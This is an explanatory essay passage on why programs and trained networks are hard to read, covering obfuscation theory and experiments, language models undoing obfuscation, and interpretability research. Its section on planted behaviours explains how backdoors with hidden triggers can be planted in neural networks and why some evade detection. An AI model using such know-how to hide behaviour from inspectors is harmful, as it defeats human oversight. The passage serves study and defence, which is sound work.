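With p = 0.01, this comes to about 2.3 million for one of Tempus's watches and about 1,170 for one of Hora's, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. (Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted only about five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and take all ten.) Simon thought evolution favours organisms made of stable subsystems for the same reason.

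This argument depends on unfinished work falling apart, which never happened in Thompson's experiment. Every string of 1,800 bits was a complete circuit, and a change only had to improve the score. A neural network is likewise complete from the first step of its training. Neither process needs stable subassemblies, so we shouldn't expect either to produce neat modules by default. Trained networks contain some recognisable structure, such as the car detector that draws on wheel detectors, but they often use the same neurons for several unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition.

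The argument from human limits also has a gap, since people built SHRDLU and the climate models. Those limits apply to each change a person makes, not to the sum of the changes. A programmer who adds a kludge has to understand only enough to get the right result that day. After twenty years, a hundred such programmers can produce something that none of them could have designed. People can also get around their limits by trial and error, as climate scientists do when they tune a model.

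Collective understanding also depends on the people who share it. O'Loughlin notes that no individual scientist fully knows how a modern climate model was conceived, built and tuned, and that knowledge of the tuning mostly stays at the institution that did it. If engineers had found a laptop before anyone had built a computer, its modular design would still have helped them take it apart. They would soon have identified the battery and the screen, but they would have had no specialists to ask about the processor.

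Modularity may also make a design larger or less effective. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. If automatic methods get better results without modules, developers have a reason to abandon them. How much they would lose by keeping them probably depends on the task. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a researcher in probabilistic programming thought that readable models might be worse at picking up low-level visual patterns, but not at learning how something like a piece of furniture fits together.

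## Deliberate obfuscation: what can be proved and what has been measured

Developers also obfuscate programs deliberately, for example by replacing names, inserting code that never runs or rearranging the instructions. In 1976 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman speculated that a compiler designed to make programs hard to understand might allow a new kind of encryption. Someone could publish a scrambled program for encrypting messages, and nobody could work out from it how to decrypt them.

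Whether any tool could do this for every program depends on how much the scrambled program has to hide.

### Virtual black-box obfuscation

A very ambitious goal would be to make a program's code no more useful than the program in a locked box, where people can type in inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, turn this idea into a definition. A virtual black-box obfuscator O takes any program P and produces a program O(P) that meets three conditions:

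- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P. If P has size n, for example, O(P) might have size n³, but not 2ⁿ.
- Whatever an efficient algorithm can find out from the code of O(P), another efficient algorithm can find out almost as well just by running P.

In symbols, the last condition says that for every efficient algorithm A there is an efficient algorithm S such that

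|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

Here Sᴾ means that S knows P's size, |P|, and can run P on inputs of its choice, but can't see P's code. The function α is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial.

A and S each answer a single yes-or-no question. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because they wanted to prove that even this is impossible. If A could output anything, it could print the code of O(P), which S usually couldn't reproduce.

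Some programs meet the definition trivially because people can learn what they compute just by running them. For example, anyone who knows roughly how parking fees work can find the rate and the members' discount in the earlier parking function by trying a few inputs. Obfuscation matters only for functions that people can't learn this way.

### The impossibility proof

The proof starts with two short programs that contain the same two secrets, α and β, each a random string of k bits (this α has nothing to do with the function above):

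C(x) = β if x = α, and otherwise 0

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and otherwise 0

D takes another program as its input, runs it on α and checks whether the result is β. (It gives up after a fixed number of steps, in case the other program never stops.) The proof also uses a program Z, which outputs 0 whatever the input. It then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an attacker has obfuscated versions of C and D. The attacker gives the code of C to D as input. D runs it on α, gets β and outputs 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled the two programs, because they must still do what the originals did.
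2. If the attacker has Z in place of C, the same test gives 0, except in the unlikely case that β happens to be all zeros.
3. Now suppose that the attacker can only run the programs. C looks exactly like Z unless the attacker happens to type in α, and each guess has one chance in 2ᵏ. D doesn't help, because it outputs 0 unless the attacker gives it a program that turns α into β. C is such a program, but the attacker no longer has its code.
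4. So an attacker with the code can easily tell C from Z, while an attacker without it almost never can. This contradicts the definition.

With k = 128, an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for ten billion years would have less than one chance in a trillion of finding α.

The definition covers one program at a time, so Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program with an extra input bit. The program behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. An attacker can make two copies of the code, fix the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and feed one copy to the other.

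Circuits need an additional step because a circuit accepts inputs of only one length, and the obfuscated program may be too long to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues therefore changed D so that the attacker can work through C one gate at a time, on an encrypted copy of α. This change requires one-way functions to exist, but an efficient circuit obfuscator would itself provide one. The proof therefore rules out efficient circuit obfuscators without having to assume that one-way functions exist.

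### Why some functions can still be hidden

The proof rules out a universal obfuscator, one that works on every program, because such an obfuscator would have to work on the combination of C and D, and none can. It doesn't show that obfuscation fails on every program. The combined program is unusual in that it can test a copy of itself, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived".

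They also proved some stronger results. Some programs have source code that anyone can quickly reconstruct from *any* program that does the same thing. Some encryption schemes are secure by the usual standards, but anyone can extract the secret key from any program that encrypts messages with it. The problem remains even if the obfuscator only has to handle very simple circuits or is allowed to make occasional mistakes. These examples are contrived too, but they mean a developer can't assume a program is safe just because a general-purpose tool has processed it.

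Cryptographers can hide certain useful functions. One example is a point function, which outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for everything else. A program can hide that input by storing only its one-way hash, as Jane Street's MD5 network essentially did. C is itself close to a point function, and hiding it fails only when D is available to test it.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* has to ensure that, if two circuits C₁ and C₂ are the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm A can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

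|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

where k is the size of each circuit and α is again a negligible function. One programmer might calculate the parking fee by multiplying the hours by 4, while another adds up the hours four times. After obfuscation (and some padding to make the circuits equally large), nobody could tell which method the original had used.

This doesn't guarantee that any particular secret is safe. If every circuit for a function reveals the secret, the obfuscated one will too. But if one circuit for the function hides the secret even from people who can read the circuit, obfuscating any equivalent circuit of the same size will also hide it.

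Barak and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O is as good as any other obfuscator O′. They pad the original program P until it is as large as O′(P). The padded program and O′(P) then have the same size and compute the same function, so nobody can tell O's output on one from its output on the other. Anyone who has O′(P) can run O on it, so O's output on the padded program can't reveal more than O′(P) does.

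With unlimited time, such an obfuscator is easy to build. It lists all circuits up to a given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. Barak and colleagues thought this offered only "very slight" hope of an efficient method.

Cryptographers later proposed efficient methods, but many of these relied on new assumptions that others then broke. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, proved that the method exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard enough:

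- solving linear equations when every answer contains a small error (learning with errors, or LWE);
- solving linear equations when a small fraction of the answers are completely wrong (learning parity with noise, or LPN, here in a version that uses a large prime number);
- telling certain related elements from random ones in groups that cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves (SXDH);
- telling the output of a very simple random-number generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, from truly random bits.

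"Hard enough" here means that even attackers whose computing time grows almost exponentially can't solve them.

The theorem limits the program's growth to a polynomial, but that may still be far too much. In a hypothetical case where size grew with the fifth power, a circuit of 1,000 gates would become one of 10¹⁵ gates. The method still seems to require far too much computation for ordinary software, and commercial obfuscators don't come with this kind of proof.

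### What commercial obfuscators do

Commercial tools combine simpler tricks. Applied to the parking function, three of them might give this:

```c
int f(int a, int b) {
    int v = 0, s = 2;
    while (s != 0) {
        if (s == 3) { v = v - 3; s = 0; }
        else if (a * (a + 1) % 2 == 0) { v = a * 4; s = b ? 3 : 0; }
        else { v = a * 7; s = 3; }
    }
    return v;
}
```

The original names have been removed, a technique called identifier renaming. The loop hides the order of the steps because the variable s determines which one runs next, a technique called control-flow flattening. The test on a × (a + 1) is an opaque predicate, a condition whose result the obfuscator knows but a reader has to work out. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even and the line with a × 7 never runs.

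### Students attacking obfuscated games and chat programs

In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) measured how much obfuscation hinders people. Seventy-four students at four universities took part in five experiments. They received decompiled code for two Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat program, each a little over 1,000 lines long. Opaque predicates roughly tripled that length. The students could run the programs and use a debugger.

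Each student had two two-hour sessions and attacked one program in each. Two tasks tested whether students understood the code, for example by asking them to find the lines that count the car's laps. Two others asked them to make changes that a cheat might want, such as giving the car endless fuel. The table shows the results of the change tasks in the three experiments that compared obfuscated code with clear code. The times are averages for correct changes only.

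| Students and method | Correct changes, clear code | Correct changes, obfuscated code | Time, clear and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's students, renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 and 14.8 minutes |
| PhD students, renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 and 9.9 minutes |
| Master's students, opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 and 8.6 minutes |

Renaming significantly reduced the number of correct changes in both groups. The master's students had a success rate of 83% with clear code and 40% with renamed code, and the PhD students had rates of 87% and 60%. Ceccato and colleagues describe success as about seven and four times more likely with clear code, but these figures are odds ratios.

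Renaming didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers to the comprehension questions, but students took about two and a half times as long to find them. The average time rose from 7.4 to 19.0 minutes for the master's students and from 4.8 to 12.5 minutes for the PhD students. These averages exclude students who failed, so the true delay was probably longer.

Correct changes took longer with opaque predicates but were no less common. In another experiment, bachelor's students took an average of 32.9 minutes to answer a comprehension question correctly about code with renamed identifiers, and 17.9 minutes about code with opaque predicates. They completed two of 38 changes, both in code with opaque predicates. A similar comparison with master's students found no significant difference.

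The students' questionnaires suggest that renaming, the simpler trick, worked better because it made the right part of the program harder to find. Someone who wants endless fuel can search clear code for the word "fuel", and then needs to understand only a few lines. Opaque predicates leave such words in place, and anyone who runs the program in a debugger can see which branches it never takes.

The result may not apply to every kind of opaque predicate. Existing tools produced code that decompilers couldn't handle, so the researchers wrote a weaker version that left the code readable.

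Tricks that disguise data may work better than either. In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella (2016) tested VarMerge, which combines variables, much as someone might store 2 and 31 as 2031. Students attacked two C programs, and VarMerge cut successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

### Predicting what a short function will do

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) showed 50 computer science undergraduates short Python and JavaScript functions and asked what each would output for a given input. Each student answered 12 questions without being able to run the code. Some functions had meaningless names, some had misleading names, and some had altered control flow.

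Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same questions to seven small language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models. The other five models never scored above 24%.

| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 64 | 45 |
| Meaningless names | 39 | 64 | 44 |
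| Misleading names | 38 | 52 | 34 |
| Altered control flow | 34 | 57 | 38 |
| Meaningless names and altered control flow | 31 | 56 | 33 |

Students also took about a minute longer on the obfuscated versions than on the originals, which averaged 140 seconds. The nine-point fall in accuracy is less certain. With only about 120 answers for each version, a rough calculation suggests that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

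Renaming hardly affected the students in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, but it was the more effective technique in the experiments by Ceccato and colleagues. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. A reader doesn't have to search for anything in a 15-line function, but does have to follow each step to predict its output. Nguyen and colleagues had also replaced nearly all the function names with "myFunct", even in the unobfuscated version, so the most helpful name was already missing.

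Misleading names lowered both of the better models' scores much more than meaningless names did. This is the danger of McDermott's wishful mnemonics, except that here somebody chose the wrong names deliberately. The scores are averages over many prompts, including some that added distractions or limited the answer to 50 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), so they don't show the models at their best.

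### How well language models undo obfuscation

Other experiments give conflicting results on which tricks reduce language models' accuracy most. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B correctly predicted 76% of outputs on one set of programs, but only 40% after renaming. Control-flow flattening lowered accuracy only to 73%. On another set, flattening had the larger effect, with accuracy falling from 83% to 75% after renaming and to 68% after flattening.

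The researchers then changed how much attention the model paid to different parts of the code, without retraining it. Its score on the renamed programs from the first set rose from 40% to 78%, slightly higher than its score on the original code. The programs were as obfuscated as before, so most of the difficulty had come from how this model read them.

Recovering the original names is harder. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on code from 51 recent Java projects. The models were good at spotting which names an obfuscator had replaced, with a best score of 92% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But they recovered the exact original name at most 16% of the time. That figure understates their ability, because many of the wrong names were reasonable. For example, one model wrote "logger" where the programmer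 had written "log".

Tests on compiled programs show that combining techniques is more effective. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025) found that flattening offered little protection against language models. All the models failed or needed an expert's help when the obfuscator combined several techniques, or when it replaced simple arithmetic with a more complicated equivalent. For example, a + b can be replaced with (a XOR b) + 2 × (a AND b), where XOR and AND work on the binary digits of the two numbers.

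*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) used more than two million obfuscated versions of 2,092 programs. Under heavy obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 63% for preserving a program's meaning, compared with 58% for a model trained to undo obfuscation. The score combines two measures of similarity, so it doesn't mean that 63% of the programs worked.

Most of the models in these experiments were small or had come out by early 2025. Much stronger ones have appeared since, so the results probably underestimate what an attacker with a current model could do.

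### Planted behaviours in neural networks

Someone who trains or modifies a neural network can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors.

Paul Christiano and colleagues asked when defence is possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender:

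1. The attacker starts with a function f from some class of functions, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
2. A random draw determines the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with another function from the same class, which gives a different answer for the trigger but agrees with f on nearly all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

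The defender can examine the whole function but never gets to compare the two versions.

If computing time is unlimited, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning a function in the class from examples. Suppose 1,000 random examples are enough to learn such a function well. The defender runs the suspicious function on 1,000 random inputs and learns a new function from the results. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the examples include an affected input. The new function will therefore probably give the original answer for the trigger, and the defender can see that the suspicious function's answer is different.

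This defence works only if the planted change is rare compared with the number of examples the defender needs. Richer classes of functions require more examples. The trigger also has to be random, because the learned function will still be wrong for a few inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger might pick one of those. Real attackers usually can choose the trigger, as Jane Street did when it used the digits of pi.

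When computing time is limited, defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each path. In a tree of moderate size, a random input rarely takes a path that almost no other inputs take. But to change the answer for one trigger and hardly anything else, an attacker normally has to put the trigger on such a path. The defender can therefore follow a suspicious input through the tree and flag it if its path is very rare, without learning the tree from examples.

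Efficient defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. The attacker can start with a function whose outputs look random, so the outputs on other inputs give no clue to the correct output on the trigger. The attacker then uses indistinguishability obfuscation to hide the special case in the code. Christiano and colleagues use this method to show that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. The theorem of Jain and colleagues therefore affects what inspectors can hope to do, even though applying it to ordinary software seems to require too much computation.

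Large neural networks can imitate many circuits, so there is probably no defence that works for every possible network. But an attacker has to deliberately construct the networks that defeat a defence, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. Experiments, such as audits of models with planted objectives, are needed to measure how well people can find planted behaviour in trained models.

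### Slowing a reader down and stopping one

Ceccato and colleagues expected people to understand obfuscated code eventually, and the techniques they tested only slow readers down. A delay can still be useful. If obfuscation makes an attack on a game take ten hours instead of five, it protects a company that changes the game's code every eight hours, but it makes little difference to one that updates the game once a year.

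Average delays may also be misleading, because one successful attacker can share the method with everyone else. Renaming slowed the typical attack but did not reliably slow the best attackers. In the experiment with master's students, the fastest correct answer to one question took 25 minutes with renamed code and one minute with clear code. But in three of the PhD students' eight tasks across the two programs, the fastest student with renamed code was quicker than the fastest with clear code.

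Cryptographic obfuscation can stop a reader from learning a secret, however skilled they are, as long as its assumptions hold. Some may not hold forever, since a large enough quantum computer would break SXDH, one of the four assumptions that Jain and colleagues used. The secret also has to be hard to guess, unlike the two English words that Jane Street used.

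## Why trained neural networks are hard to read even when tiny

Unlike an obfuscated program, which was made from a readable version, a trained network may never have had one. This is easiest to see when a network's weights would fit on a page and its makers have published all of them.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, released a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each, compared with many billions in the largest language models. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights and could explain only part of it.

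Nobody hid anything here. ARC knows the task, the training method and every weight, and so does anyone who downloads the collection.

### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of n numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. For 3, 1, 5, 2 the answer is the first position, which holds the 3. They are recurrent networks, meaning that they read one number at a time and update a small memory, called the hidden state, after each. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the inputs, and h is a hidden state of d neurons, the whole computation is

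h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh · hₜ + W_hi · xₜ), for t = 0, 1, ..., n − 1

scores = W_oh · hₙ

The network's answer is the position with the highest score. W_hi has d weights, W_hh has d × d, and W_oh has n × d. The network has no biases.

| Neurons (d) | Sequence length (n) | Weights | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
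| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partly |

The accuracies are for random inputs from a standard bell curve.

### Ten weights and 40 bits

With only two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC wrote down weights that solve this perfectly:

- W_hi = (+1, −1)
- W_hh has rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1)
- W_oh has rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1)

Given 3 and then 5, the hidden state is (3, 0) after the first step. After the second, it is (ReLU(−3 + 5), ReLU(3 − 5)), or (2, 0), so the network has subtracted one number from the other. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which is correct.

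The trained network is messier. ARC first rescaled its neurons, which changes the weights but not the outputs, as in the XOR example. The signs then matched those of the hand-built version, but most of the sizes didn't. Because of the ReLUs, the difference between the two scores follows a different formula in each of six regions, depending on the inputs. The formulas all have the form

score₁ − score₀ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

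where a₀ and a₁ are positive. This should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. In four of the regions it is enough to check which coefficient is bigger. In one of them, for example, x₁ is the larger number, both numbers are positive and a₁ is bigger than a₀, so the result has to be negative.

The other two regions contain the cases where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal. There the network would be right every time only if a₀ and a₁ were exactly equal, and they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. If we plot x₀ against x₁, the line along which the network changes its answer is therefore tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct one. The inputs between the two lines form a pair of thin wedges. Bell-curve inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

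2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

ARC then asked how much of this success the explanation had merely noted, without giving a reason for it. Its method, called surprise accounting, charges one bit for each check that had an even chance of coming out the other way:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1;
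- 4 bits for which coefficient is bigger in each of four regions;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

The total is 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the weights, which roughly measures how unlikely random weights are to do as well. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But it didn't measure that amount separately, so whether the network is fully understood is partly a matter of judgement.

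Checking every region works only because there are few of them. The 16-neuron network applies ReLU 160 times while processing ten numbers, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ on-off patterns, although most may never occur. An explanation that listed these patterns would soon be longer than the weights. Even for the 32-weight network, ARC had to save work by treating parts that were nearly mirror images as exact mirror images. Estimating the network's accuracy this way was about as efficient as testing it on random inputs.

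### What five of the sixteen neurons do

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for groups of neurons that the others barely affect. It found that neurons 2 and 4 (counting from 0) nearly follow these rules:

- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The sequence 3, 1, 5, 2 shows what they do:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
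| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far. Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 is active only when a new number beats it, by the amount of the difference. (If every number is negative, the sum stays at 0.)

Neuron 7 uses this pair to calculate how far the newest number falls short of the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the comparison. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest number becomes the new maximum.

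ARC used the idea to hand-build a network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is 99% accurate, so the idea works, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and small errors from approximation add up as the analysis moves on to more complicated neurons.

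Readers on the forum where ARC cross-posted the work got somewhat further. One found a simple formula that accounts for about 99% of the variation in the signals reaching neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but it doesn't explain how the network keeps track of where the second-largest number was.

Martin Keane found that the network's accuracy rose to 100% when all inputs except the two largest were set to zero. This suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes the network's mistakes. Disabling almost any neuron made the network much worse, so little of it could be ignored. The network also seemed to represent its answer in two ways, depending on which of the two largest numbers came first. Someone in the discussion asked Keane to estimate the network's accuracy from these findings,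 deducing from the weights what Keane had so far only observed. Keane posted a further analysis but wasn't sure it met the challenge's requirements.

### Is ARC's standard of understanding too high?

For ARC, explaining a network means producing a *mechanistic estimate*, a prediction of how well the network performs that is deduced from its weights rather than inferred from test runs. ARC has challenged other researchers to produce one for the 432-weight network that is as accurate as random testing for the same amount of computing.

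Random testing is hard to beat as a way to estimate this network's accuracy. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Those runs would typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. To match this, an analyst has to account for the combined effect of all 16 neurons at least as precisely, with no more computation.

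A reasonable objection is that "understanding" doesn't usually mean this. Someone can know how a pump works and be able to repair it without being able to calculate from the drawings how often it will fail. On this view, the account of neurons 2 and 4 counts as understanding part of the network, whether or not anyone can calculate the network's accuracy from it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations in a formal language that an algorithm would read, and allows them to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An explanation could therefore meet ARC's standard without helping any human understand the network. If opacity is a relation between a system and its reader, ARC is asking whether a network is opaque to a well-designed algorithm.

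The comparison with random testing can be misleading too. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that for a very rare event, such as a random combination opening a lock, a guess of zero is extremely accurate and takes no work. Similarly, a guess that the ten-weight network is always right would be off by only 1 in 13,000, and random testing would need about 13,000 runs to do better on average. Surprise accounting handles this better, because a guess with no explanation behind it leaves the network's success just as surprising.

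Still, a test as demanding as predicting the network's accuracy exposes gaps in explanations that sound right. Shrager read a sensible argument into a faulty proof, and Willison published invented code with convincing labels. An explanation about leaving out numbers one at a time could mislead in the same way, because it sounds complete but covers only five of the 16 neurons. ARC's failure to meet its own standard therefore shows that nobody in these exchanges had explained the whole network, but it doesn't show that people can't understand it.

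### Random weights are easier to predict than trained ones

ARC has since beaten random testing on much larger networks, but only untrained ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), ordinary layered networks like the XOR example, whose weights are random. The method starts with the distribution of possible inputs and calculates the averages, variances and further statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without ever running the network on an input.

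ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests of an estimation method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases the method was as accurate as random testing while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimized it for hardware.

A random network has no mechanism to discover, and its activations roughly follow a bell curve, so a few statistics describe them well. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and researchers would have to specify which ones the method should track. ARC expects identifying them to be much harder. The difficulty therefore comes from the structure that training adds, which also makes the network useful.

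### Three features in two dimensions

One kind of structure that training can produce is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that has to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose there are three features and only two dimensions, and the network gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, it measures how far h points along that feature's arrow. An arrow gives 1 along itself and −0.5 along each of the other two. With b = 0, the results are:

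| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature comes back perfectly because the ReLU removes the negative readings. Two come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

Whether this is better than giving two features a dimension each and losing the third depends on how often features occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the cases with any active feature involve more than one, but that share rises to 57% if each is active half the time.

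The ReLU is essential. Elhage and colleagues give a formula for the error of a version without it, which for equally important features is

Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference between them. Dropping one feature costs 1. The three arrows at 120 degrees cost 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so a network without the ReLU does better to drop a feature. With the ReLU, the interference costs nothing as long as only one feature is active.

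The trained networks behaved as this suggests. A network with two dimensions in which to store five features of unequal importance stored only the two most important when features were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

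In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. They also caution that it is very unclear how far results from the small networks they studied carry over to real ones.

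Superposition makes the weights hard to read because a single number can mean more than one thing. In the triangle, the first coordinate of h might be −0.5 because of the second feature or the third, and only the other coordinate shows which. Superposition could also help explain ARC's difficulty, though ARC hasn't shown that it is the reason. The hand-built network, which uses separate parts, needed 22 neurons to do what the trained one approximates with 16, and Keane found two of the trained network's calculations sharing the same few dimensions.

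### A larger network that was easier to explain

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explained a network with roughly 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the one ARC failed to explain. The network had learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, which is called modular addition. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 9 plus 5 giving 2.

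They found that the network used the clock idea almost literally. It turned each number into positions on several circles, and combined the angles of the two inputs a and b. It then gave each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the whole number k sets how fast the numbers go round a circle. A term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One circle isn't enough in practice, since with k = 1 an answer that is one too high still gets 0.998. The network they studied most closely used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one above it scores about −2.

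To check the account, they removed the five frequencies from the network's calculation, which ruined its performance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved it. This test was easier than ARC's because it didn't require them to derive the network's accuracy from its weights.

The modular addition network was easier to explain because one short formula accounts for many of its weights. The researchers could also recognise the formula, much as Alex recognised MD5, because it comes from well-known mathematics. Finding the second-largest number is easy for a programmer, but a network with too few neurons to do it properly may have learned a collection of compromises that no short formula describes. Even for modular addition, researchers later found that training can produce networks that use different procedures.

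### Tracing one answer through a large model

For large language models, researchers have mostly settled for explaining one answer at a time. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, replaces some of a model's layers with a substitute trained to give nearly the same outputs. The substitute has far more features than the original has neurons, and only a few are active at once, so a person can often say what each one responds to. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the next word, and show the results in a diagram called an attribution graph.

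For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

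Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes further limits. The graphs do not fully explain attention, the process by which a model decides which earlier words to use. The connections between features are also noisy when averaged over all text, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. Because these methods explain a substitute for the model, the result may partly reflect the researchers' choice of substitute.

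### Training a network to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training networks to be easier to read from the start. They trained transformers, the design behind current language models, on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder for training to spread a concept across many neurons.

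They tested the networks on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) networks that predicted code equally well.

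The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections:

1. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another shows which type it is.
2. Later in the network, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. It copies the second signal to the current position, where it makes the matching mark the most likely next output.

The circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a patient reader might have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

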